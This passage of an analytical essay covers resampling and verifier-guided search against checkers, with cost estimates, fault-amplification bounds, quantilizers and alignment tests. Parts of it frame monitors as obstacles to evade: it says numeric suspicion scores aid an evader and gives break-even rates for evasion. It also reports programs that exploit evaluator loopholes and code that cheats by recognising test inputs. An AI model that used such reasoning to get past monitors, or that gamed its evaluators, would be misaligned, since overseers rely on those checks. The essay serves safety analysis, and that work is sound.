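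The experimental results are much more modest than the theoretical ones. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the intended spread of lengths better than forward-only sampling. The two methods did about equally well on the types of test case and the number of distinct ones. On a synthetic task designed to delay the checker's feedback, VGB found passing outputs faster. Across the experiments, however, its benefits mostly required more computation.

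### Wider searches that find fewer answers

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how imperfect step checkers affect beam search. They used school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, with 7-billion-parameter Mistral and DeepSeekMath models as generators. One kind of checker, a *value model*, was trained only on whether finished solutions were right, and estimated the chance that a partial solution would reach the right answer. The other kind, a *process reward model*, was trained on labelled steps and predicted whether the latest step was correct.

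They compared coverage for equal numbers of finished solutions. With one finished solution, search guided by the process reward model solved over 20 percentage points more of GSM8K than a single ordinary attempt. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind ordinary attempts, and at 32 it trailed them by about 5 points. On MATH, ordinary attempts overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions. At 32, they were about 20 points ahead of that search and nearly 30 ahead of search guided by the process reward model.

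The decline was worse on harder problems. The table shows how many percentage points search was ahead of (+) or behind (−) ordinary sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
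| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Unfamiliar problems had a similar effect. When the training data left out level 5, search guided by the value model trailed by 32.8 points on that level, compared with 23.9 when level 5 was included.

Even these comparisons overstate how well search performed. It drew eight candidate steps for every one it kept, so each finished solution took roughly as much generation as eight ordinary attempts. Part of its early lead therefore came from extra compute, and at equal compute it would have fallen behind sooner.

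To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined failed searches that the value model had guided. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had produced valid partial solutions at some step and then discarded all of them. Generating more candidates but keeping the same number of them didn't help and sometimes reduced coverage. The larger pool had more good candidates, but it also had more bad ones that the value model could overrate.

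Yu, Li and Wang found that a search was up to 12 percentage points more likely to keep a valid candidate when it relied less on the checker, choosing survivors at random with only a mild preference for high scores. On the harder and less familiar problems, almost no preference generally worked better than a strong one. They measured this gain on individual selection steps, so its effect on complete searches remains unknown.

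Their experiments count correct answers rather than high checker scores. Someone who only wants to pass needs a high score, and keeping the highest-scoring partial solutions should produce more high-scoring solutions even while fewer are correct. The results are therefore not evidence that guided search makes passing harder. They are more relevant to evasion when a system guides its search with one checker but has to pass another. If the first checker is a poor imitation of the real monitor, the system could easily discard outputs that the monitor would have accepted.

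### Stronger checkers

In an older experiment, guided search exploited its checker. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of PaLM 2, a Google model, on MATH problems with up to 256 attempts per problem in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. With small budgets, beam search clearly beat using the same checker to choose among finished solutions. With large budgets, it often did worse. Some of the solutions it chose ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The most powerful search they tried, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the compute it used.

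Snell and colleagues found that guided search did harm on easy problems and helped on fairly hard ones, whereas Yu, Li and Wang found that it did the most harm on hard ones. The results probably differ because the studies measured success differently. Snell and colleagues used the checker to pick one final answer under both methods, so its mistakes also hurt ordinary sampling on hard problems. Yu, Li and Wang counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct, which assumes that the final selection is perfect. Guided search therefore looks better when the final selection is unreliable and worse when something like a proof checker can pick out the correct answer.

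Snell and colleagues nearly matched the results of 64 ordinary attempts with 16 by choosing the best method for each level of difficulty. That comparison leaves out the 2,048 attempts per problem they used to estimate difficulty.

They also trained a model to revise its answers when given up to four earlier ones. A chain of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts, even though revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones.

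In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of checker quality by changing only the checker. They ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, keeping up to four partial solutions at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from an ordinary single attempt to the widest search.

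| Generator | Scored by the model's own confidence | Scored by a process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

They also propose a limit on the useful number of candidates per step:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Here Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong candidates, and σ is the size of the checker's random error. The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 16 when it is 2.33, and 91 when it is 3. A modest improvement in the checker can therefore allow a much larger search.

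The formula is less successful at explaining why search can do worse than no search. It assumes that random errors are equally large for all candidates. As with best-of-n, such errors alone cannot make selection worse than a random choice. The limit marks roughly where the checker stops being reliable, not where search becomes harmful. The losses for Llama and Mistral probably had another cause, such as a systematic preference for fluent but wrong steps.

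A checker's quality also depends on which generator's solutions it scores. Snell and colleagues found that a process reward model trained on GPT-4's solutions was easy to exploit when it scored solutions from PaLM 2. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise notes that process reward models trained on a different generator's outputs often give inaccurate scores.

Newer checkers have made moderate searches more useful. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that beam search with a process reward model made a 3-billion-parameter model about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter one on three sets of mathematics problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a step checker on both step labels and final outcomes. In searches that kept four partial solutions and tried 12 continuations of each, this checker beat one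 trained only on final outcomes by 4.9%.

The gains are less consistent on open-ended questions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model scored unfinished answers against a list of criteria. Larger searches always did better than smaller ones, but for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, search still did worse than writing an answer without it. These newer searches kept at most five partial answers at a time, so they don't show whether performance still declines at larger sizes.

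### Evolving programs against an evaluator

Guided search can also build on finished attempts. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes modified versions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers become the basis for the next round, so the search keeps useful improvements and doesn't have to find them again.

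Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that optimizes some numerical measure. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several cases. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of language-model outputs, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, needed millions. On one fairly simple problem, beating the published bound cost a few dollars in language-model fees.

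The number of model outputs greatly understates the amount of searching. Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution, each with a time limit such as 100 seconds, so a single call to the language model could lead to millions of quick tests. This approach makes sense when testing takes far less compute than generating, as it does for many mathematical objects. It would not help against a slow checker or one that limits the number of submissions.

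The form of the score also affects how well the search works. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, because the count doesn't improve when two cylinders move closer together without touching. Graded scores like this help evolutionary search in the same way that step verdicts help beam search, by rewarding progress before anything passes. A monitor that reports a numerical suspicion score therefore helps an evader more than one that returns only a yes or no.

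Other developers have reproduced the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Good results still depend on people who can design the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts working for months to find the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

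### When the search finds a flaw

Much of that work goes into closing gaps in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a loophole instead of solving the problem. For example, if an evaluator tests only selected points to decide whether a function is positive, the search may find one that is positive at those points and negative between them.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two such failures in a search for better ways to manage a language model's memory. In both, the evaluator did not enforce a condition that every valid program should meet. In one case, the researchers added the missing check, repaired the affected programs and retested them. In the other, they discarded the search's final program and reported an earlier one. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) gives another example, a load-balancing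 program that scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it was meant to balance.

Flaws like these do more damage in an evolutionary search than in rejection sampling, where each attempt is independent, because a program that exploits a flaw can become the parent of many others. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single such program with an inflated score can take over the population and make the rest of the search worthless. The false-accept rate can rise during the search, so the accuracy ceiling calculated from a fixed rate no longer applies.

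Changing the search method may do little to reduce this kind of exploitation. *SpecBench* (2026) compared three search strategies for coding agents on long software tasks and found that the choice of strategy mattered less than the underlying model's capability. Restricting what the model can change seems more promising. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

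A separate final check can also catch solutions that exploit the evaluator. For one geometric problem, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a construction, a second AI system to write a proof that it worked, and a third to translate the proof into Lean. The numerical evaluator only had to guide the search, because Lean checked the final proof. In higher dimensions the proofs were too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

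For programs without a formal proof, *Effective Harness Engineering* uses a second AI agent to read each high-scoring program and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs cannot become parents. This keeps obvious exploits from spreading, but it also makes the agent part of the checker that programs must pass. A long enough search may end up favouring flaws that neither the evaluator nor the agent detects, because programs with those flaws can still become parents.

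## When does the compute cost stop mattering?

Resampling pays for itself when a pass is worth more than the attempts it takes to get one. If each attempt costs k, including the check, and a pass is worth V, then by the 1/p law a pass costs k/p on average. The search is worth running when

p > k/V

Suppose a pass is worth $1,000. If each attempt costs one cent, the break-even pass rate is one in 100,000. A searcher whose attempts pass one time in 10,000 will spend $100 on average, and only one search in 20 will cost more than about $300. If each attempt is a long agent run that costs $50, the break-even rate is one in 20. A searcher with the same one-in-10,000 pass rate would then spend an average of $500,000 to gain $1,000.

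A searcher who knows the pass rate faces the same decision before every attempt, however many have failed. Otherwise, each failure lowers the searcher's estimate of the pass rate, and the searcher should stop when it drops below k/V. For the tasks described earlier, whose pass rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, the chance of passing on the next attempt after n failures is 1/(100 + n). A searcher paying one cent per attempt should give up after about 99,900 failures, having spent $999. A searcher paying $50 per attempt should not start, because the first attempt has only a 1% chance of passing.

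False passes reduce V, the average value of a pass. In the earlier example, 2% of attempts were correct and the checker accepted 5% of wrong ones, so the pass rate was 6.8% but only 28% of passes were correct. Suppose each attempt costs $50, a correct output is worth $1,000 and a false pass is worth nothing. An average pass is then worth about $280, which raises the break-even pass rate to 18%, from 5% if every pass were correct. At a pass rate of 6.8%, sampling would lose money.

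The price of getting the same output another way also limits how much a passing output is worth. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compared k/p, the expected cost of a passing output, for ten language models with the cost of hiring a human expert, and took the cheaper option for each problem. On problems from AIME, the mathematics competition, the average cost was $15.33 when the choice was between the expert and a small Llama model, and $2.03 when it was between the expert and o3-mini. But on two-digit addition, o3-mini cost over 20 times as much as the Llama model.

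### What an attempt costs in 2026

An attempt with a short output can realistically cost one cent. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, so a 1,000-token prompt and an 800-token answer cost one cent. The same attempt costs four cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at the same prices as Astra, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. Repeated attempts at one prompt can be slightly cheaper, because OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal rate to reread input it has stored.

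A price list OpenAI published earlier in 2026 includes a much cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. The same attempt costs a twentieth of a cent with Luna, which is an eightieth of the price with Astra. If checking is free, Luna gets a pass for less money as long as its pass rate is more than an eightieth of Astra's.

Checking is rarely free, though. OpenAI rents small isolated machines for running code at three cents per 20 minutes, with a five-minute minimum where it bills by the minute. Running the tests there would cost at least three quarters of a cent, 15 times as much as generating the attempt with Luna. Luna would then be the cheaper choice only if its pass rate were at least about a sixth of Astra's. As generation gets cheaper, checking makes up more of the bill, and it becomes worth paying for a better generator to avoid wasted checks.

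Agent runs cost far more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task, and that costs varied most between runs on the most expensive problems. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* an average cost of $10.85 per task across nine demanding evaluations. At the lowest effort setting, the average was $4.47, but scores were also lower. The Decoder reported $17.79 per task for Claude Opus 5 on office work that involved thousands of input files. If a pass is worth $1,000, attempts at these three costs break even at pass rates of about 1.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%, respectively.

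Capability results often leave out k. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for cost data on its time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. METR explained that the headline figures show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost. A developer who knows that an agent succeeds half the time, but not what it costs to run, cannot tell whether it is worth using.

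### How fast the break-even rate falls

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to below $0.50 three years later. But newer models often use more tokens per answer, so the price of completing a task is a better guide.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year among the best-value models. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed a factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the estimate for one science benchmark as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

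Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, found that costs fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Its later analysis gives a factor of very roughly 5 to 10. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost.

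The newest figures show a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% per year between January 2025 and July 2026 (confidence interval 10% to 59%). Prices for the same model fell by only about 7% per year, so most of the quality-adjusted decline came from better models. Zhu's data did not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

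The table shows how long the cost of an attempt would take to fall from $50 to 50 cents at each rate. That drop would lower the break-even pass rate from one in 20 to one in 2,000 if a pass is worth $1,000.

| Estimate | Price falls each year by | Years to fall from $50 to $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper end | a factor of 10 | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | a factor of 5 | 2.9 |
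| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | a factor of 3 | 4.2 |
| Zhu, per token | 40% | 9.0 |

The figures showing faster price declines describe the best deals, which matter most to a searcher who can switch models freely. But Zhu's data are more recent, and a plan that depends on prices falling tenfold every year seems risky.

All these estimates also hold performance fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. A searcher who needs the latest model for every attempt may therefore see no savings.

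Cheaper attempts can also reduce V. If anyone can buy a working date function for a few cents, nobody will pay $1,000 for one. The value of getting a faulty output past a monitor doesn't depend on a market in this way, so falling prices are likely to lower the break-even rate for evasion by the full amount.

### Paying for the search once

With plain resampling, the hundredth pass costs as much as the first. Training on accepted outputs turns most of that into a one-time expense. If it raises the pass rate on similar tasks from p₀ to p₁, and collecting the data and training cost F in total, the developer recovers the money after

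N = F / (k/p₀ − k/p₁)

further passes.

Suppose an attempt costs one cent and one in 1,000 passes, so each pass costs $10. Collecting 2,000 accepted outputs costs $20,000, and training on them costs another $1,000. If training raises the pass rate to 50%, each later pass costs two cents, and the developer breaks even after 2,105 further passes. After 10,000 further passes, the developer has spent $21,200 in total, while resampling at the original pass rate would have cost $100,000 for those 10,000. If the developer needed the first 2,000 outputs anyway, training adds only $1,000, which the developer recovers after 101 further passes. At a pass rate close to 100%, each new accepted output would cost about one cent.

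Gains this large are not guaranteed. In the software-repair experiment described earlier, training only on accepted runs improved the share of problems solved by 2.4%. Suppose each run costs $50 and training raises the pass rate from 40% to 42.4%. The cost of a pass falls from $125 to about $118, so it takes roughly 14,000 passes to recover a training bill of $100,000. Training saves the most when the starting pass rate is low, but a low pass rate also makes the training data expensive.

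Developers can do the same with best-of-n. *BOND* (2024), an early method for this, trains a model to imitate the answers that best-of-n would select, so that a single draw is roughly as good as the best of n. If the imitation is perfect, one draw from the trained model gets a higher reward-model score than one from the original 80% of the time for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of this training can make the model at most as good as best-of-n from the starting model. Repeated rounds can go further. *BOND* already used them, and *Faster WIND* (2024) describes how the model that supplies the draws changes gradually between rounds. The best of four draws, each already the best of four, is the best of 16, so five perfect rounds with n = 4 would match best-of-1,024 with only 20 draws per training prompt.

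This also removes a limit on overoptimization. Few developers would pay for 1,024 draws for each user question, but many could afford 20 draws per prompt during training. If the true score peaks at about 150 attempts, as in the earlier example for reward models, the trained model would be well past the peak on every answer, and developers couldn't tell from its running costs.

The initial expense can still be large. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that each training update on best-of-n needs n new samples, which can be prohibitively expensive. With 32 draws per update at one cent each, 10,000 single-prompt updates cost $3,200. If each draw is a $50 agent run, they cost $16 million. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* also describes a compromise in which the developer keeps using best-of-n but trains the model so that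 at least one of its n answers is good. This allows more varied answers, but each final answer still requires n draws.

Sometimes delay is as much a reason to train as money. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) deals with live voice conversations, where best-of-n is impractical because the system cannot start speaking until it has finished and compared all the candidates. The researchers scored a model's turns in real dialogues and sampled alternatives to the weakest ones. They trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest. All the comparing happens before the conversation, so the caller doesn't wait for it.

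*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that, for models in general, cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This saves compute overall only if inference would otherwise have used at least 10 to 110 times as much compute as the original training. A company with millions of users may reach that level, but someone who wants only a few outputs that pass the checker almost never will.

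Training also requires access to the model's weights or to a service that trains the model for customers. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so a newcomer who wants to reduce the compute needed per pass through training must use another provider or a model with downloadable weights.

### If retries were free

Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, has a precise version of this case. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. One example is whether any choice of values makes a logical formula with n true-or-false variables true. Checking one choice is fast, but there are 2^n of them, and nobody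 knows a fast general method for finding one that works.

BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized algorithm can answer correctly with a probability of at least 2/3. BPP_path also lets the algorithm declare a run void. On every input, the algorithm must have some chance of keeping a run, and the answers it keeps must be correct with a probability of at least 2/3. Computer scientists call this *postselection*. It amounts to rejection sampling in which retries don't count toward the running time, however many there are.

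With this power, random guessing is enough to solve every problem in NP. For the formula, the algorithm does the following.

1. It picks a value for each variable at random and checks whether the formula is true.
2. If it is true, the algorithm keeps the run and answers yes.
3. If it is false, the algorithm keeps the run with probability 1/2^(n+2) and answers no. Otherwise it declares the run void.

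If the formula has no solution, every run the algorithm keeps gives the correct answer, no. If it has at least one solution, a run ends in yes with probability at least 1/2^n and in a kept no with probability less than 1/2^(n+2). A yes is then more than four times as likely as a kept no, so over 80% of the kept answers are correct. The same method works for any other problem in NP if the algorithm guesses a proof instead of a list of values.

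Without the third step, rejection sampling would run forever on a formula with no solution. That step lets the search end by answering "no", but so rarely that the search is still more likely to find a solution if even one exists.

An ordinary computer can imitate this algorithm by repeating any void run. If the chance of keeping a run is at least one in some fixed power of n, the repetition takes polynomial time, so the problem is already in BPP. Everything that BPP_path adds to BPP therefore comes from searches with lower pass rates. The generator in this argument guesses at random, and the checker is fast and makes no errors. If NP contains problems outside BPP, as most researchers believe, only the number of retries keeps this method from solving them in polynomial time.

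For a formula with 300 variables and one solution, rejection sampling with random guesses would take around 10^90 runs. With so many wrong guesses, the checker would also have to be almost perfect. If it accepted even one wrong guess in a trillion, nearly every guess it accepted would be wrong.

If retries took no compute, some problems would still be hard. A fast randomized algorithm that can query a solver for NP problems can solve anything in BPP_path, but most researchers think such an algorithm can't count a formula's solutions exactly. The argument also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so it is no evidence that a particular monitor has a tiny pass rate. A developer who relies on retries taking too much compute has to measure that rate.

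### Where cost still binds

Falling prices make little difference when pass rates are exponentially small. A tenfold price cut pays for ten times as many attempts. If the checker tests only the finished output and the generator gets each step right half the time, the same budget can then handle outputs about three steps longer. If the generator gets each step right nine times in ten, the outputs can be about 22 steps longer. A better generator or useful feedback on unfinished work can help far more than years of falling prices.

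Human review sets a minimum cost that doesn't depend on token prices. At $150 an hour, the rate that METR (2026) assumes for skilled programmers, a ten-minute review costs $25. Even if generating attempts were free, more than one in 40 would have to pass for a $1,000 pass to be worth more than the reviews needed to find it. One reviewer can examine 48 attempts in an eight-hour day, so at a pass rate of one in 1,000, the average search would take about 21 working days.

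Experiments can also make up most of the cost. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which earlier entries had already cut the training time to under 90 seconds. Each agent had constant access to four servers with high-end processors for testing its ideas. These experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper.

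Training times also vary by chance, so a single fast result is weak evidence of a real speedup. The runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR retested their final versions, neither was faster than the starting point. Ruling out lucky results takes repeated measurements, so every check uses more compute.

Physical experiments add waiting time that faster computers cannot remove. If a cell culture takes a week to give a result, one laboratory bench can test 52 attempts a year. If each test costs $500 and a pass is worth $1,000, the search is worthwhile only when more than half the attempts pass.

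Extra spending also does little once a generator has found the improvements it is able to find. METR compared its agents with human contributors, who needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents' *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which humans become the better value, was between zero and $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. METR suggests this is because agents can find only certain types of improvement, so a second run mostly looks for what the first has already found. Erol and colleagues note that if the generator cannot produce a passing output, the cost of a pass is infinite at any token price.

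## What does a pass show after many attempts?

When attempts take little compute, a search can continue through thousands of rejections, and any remaining protection depends on what a pass shows about the output. With plain resampling, selection can make a rare fault more common only up to a limit. That limit rises as the pass rate falls, and it no longer applies once the generator learns from the checker's verdicts.

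### How far selection can amplify a fault

Let b be the share of the base distribution that has some fault, such as a hidden security hole, and let p be the pass rate. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(fault | accepted) = P(fault and accepted) / p ≤ b / p

The inequality holds because the outputs that are both faulty and accepted are a subset of the faulty ones. A fault can therefore be at most 1/p times as common among accepted outputs as in the base distribution. The proof uses only the checker's pass rate, so the bound holds even for a checker designed to let the fault through.

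Under best-of-n, the chosen output can have the fault only if at least one of the n draws has it. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − b)^n, which is never more than nb, so the fault becomes at most n times as common. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the weights n·u^(n−1) introduced earlier, whose maximum, n, is at the top of the ranking. By the same reasoning, rejection sampling that stops after n attempts returns a faulty output with probability at most nb.

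For example, suppose a fault has a base probability of one in a million and the pass rate is one in 1,000. A pass takes 1,000 attempts on average, and those attempts contain 0.001 faulty outputs on average, so at most one accepted output in 1,000 has the fault, even if the checker accepts every faulty output. If it accepts a tenth of the faulty outputs, one accepted output in 10,000 has the fault. If it accepts them at the same rate as all other outputs, the figure stays at one in a million.

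A one in 1,000 risk of a faulty output may be acceptable to someone who needs a single output, but a company that accepts a million outputs a year could end up with 1,000 faulty ones.

As with heavy-tailed errors, a limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Best-of-1,000 sampling can raise the rate of the one-in-a-million fault to at most one in 1,000, but training with the same KL divergence could, in the worst case, put the fault in about 48% of outputs.

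### When the bound gives no protection

If the fault is at least as common as passing, b/p is 1 or more, and every accepted output could be faulty. This can easily happen on hard tasks. Suppose a model honestly solves a programming problem once in a million attempts, but once in 1,000 attempts it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Then about 99.9% of the passing programs are cheats. Harder tasks make honest solutions rarer but not necessarily cheats, so the bound is weakest on the tasks where people are most likely to resample.

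Using the bound also requires an estimate of b. By the 3/n rule, showing that a fault occurs in fewer than one output in a million takes about three million attempts, all checked with a test that recognises the fault and none showing it. The estimate must also come from similar tasks, because a model that rarely cheats on easy problems may cheat often on hard ones.

When the pass rate is unknown, a long run of rejections before a pass is a warning that the accepted output may be faulty. For example, 1,000 rejections in a row suggest a pass rate below 0.3%, and at that rate a fault could be more than 300 times as common among accepted outputs as in the base distribution.

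### Long tasks

When an agent applies selection at every step, the effect on the whole task depends on the kind of harm. If an agent chooses each of 100 steps by best-of-10, and a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million at every step, selection can raise that probability to at most one in 100,000 per step, which adds up to at most one in 1,000 for the task. This bound holds only if the base probability stays that low in every situation the earlier choices lead to.

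Selection can raise the probability of harm much more when the harm requires several steps to fit together and selection happens at each step. Suppose a harmful plan needs six steps, each with a base probability of one in 100, so the whole plan has a base probability of one in a trillion. Choosing the best of ten complete runs can raise that to at most one in 100 billion. Choosing the best of ten at each step can raise each step's probability almost tenfold, and the whole plan's to nearly one in a million. With the best of 100 at each step, the limit for the whole plan is about 6.5%.

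Guided search is efficient because of the same multiplication, so it can make a rare harmful plan likely as quickly as it finds a rare correct answer.

### Quantilizers

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems around this bound. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by a proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer. Quantilizing amounts to rejection sampling with the passing score set so that the pass rate is q. Sriraman and Block's remedy for best-of-n, described earlier, uses the same rule.

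*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Suppose actions can do harm that the proxy score leaves out. If this hidden harm is never negative and averages k under the base distribution, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee, because if a strategy picks some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution, all the hidden harm might lie in that action.

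*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe even if nobody knows which one is rotten, but a search for the most extreme apple might end up choosing among only bad ones.

The table shows how the guarantee changes with q, assuming that proxy scores in the base distribution are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the average hidden cost is 0.01.

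| Top share kept (q) | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Moderate selection helps a lot, but going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds only 0.7 to the score while adding 9 to the possible hidden harm.

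*Quantilizers and Generative Models* bases an objection on this pattern. A language model prompted to act like a capable, well-meaning person is a natural base distribution. To get results much better than such a person could produce, a developer has to select outputs that are rare in that distribution, and the guarantee weakens as they get rarer. The amount of selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so using a larger model may be a more efficient way to get the same improvement.

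The objection is right about the guarantee, but the actual danger rises only if harmful actions tend to score well. A comment on the post points out that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from. According to the same comment, a bigger problem is that the base distribution may be unsafe from the start. If 1% of a model's outputs come from imitating a deceptive character whose plans score highly, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% could return only those outputs.

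In Carey's analysis, a quantilizer has the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than their scores but not much better. If hidden losses have a known limit, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee, because large gains can cancel large losses in the base distribution's average, and selection may keep the actions with losses and drop the ones with gains.

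Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on recorded human play beat the maximizers in all three games. However, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping game did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theory provided a guarantee.

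Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further, because the factors of 1/q can multiply. MIRI notes that Taylor's basic quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to tasks with many steps, but it assumes that the hidden costs at different steps are independent. A plan whose harm comes from the combination of its steps violates that assumption.

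Developers may also be unwilling to accept the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, not only where its score is wrong. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

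### Discarding failed models or training them to pass

The same reasoning applies when each attempt is an entire trained model. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer intends, but only 10% of them work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes. Of the models trained this way, 9% are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass. The model the developer keeps therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and finding it takes between five and six training runs on average.

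Alternatively, the developer could penalize failing the test during training. If every misaligned model that fails is only a small change away from a misaligned model that passes, training may make that change. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from Bayes' rule, the 10% is a guess about what training would do.

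Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should keep such tests for deciding which models to discard. Others have raised several objections.

Ideas may succeed or fail together because they come from the same research community and face the same underlying problem. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. The value of a pass then depends heavily on when it happens.

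| First pass comes on | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
| Run 1 | 50% |
| Run 2 | 10% |
| Run 3 | 1.2% |

Each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. The chance is 10% when averaged over all the runs on which the first pass could come, so discarding failed models gains nothing. Real ideas probably lie between this case and full independence, so a pass after several failures deserves less trust than an immediate one.

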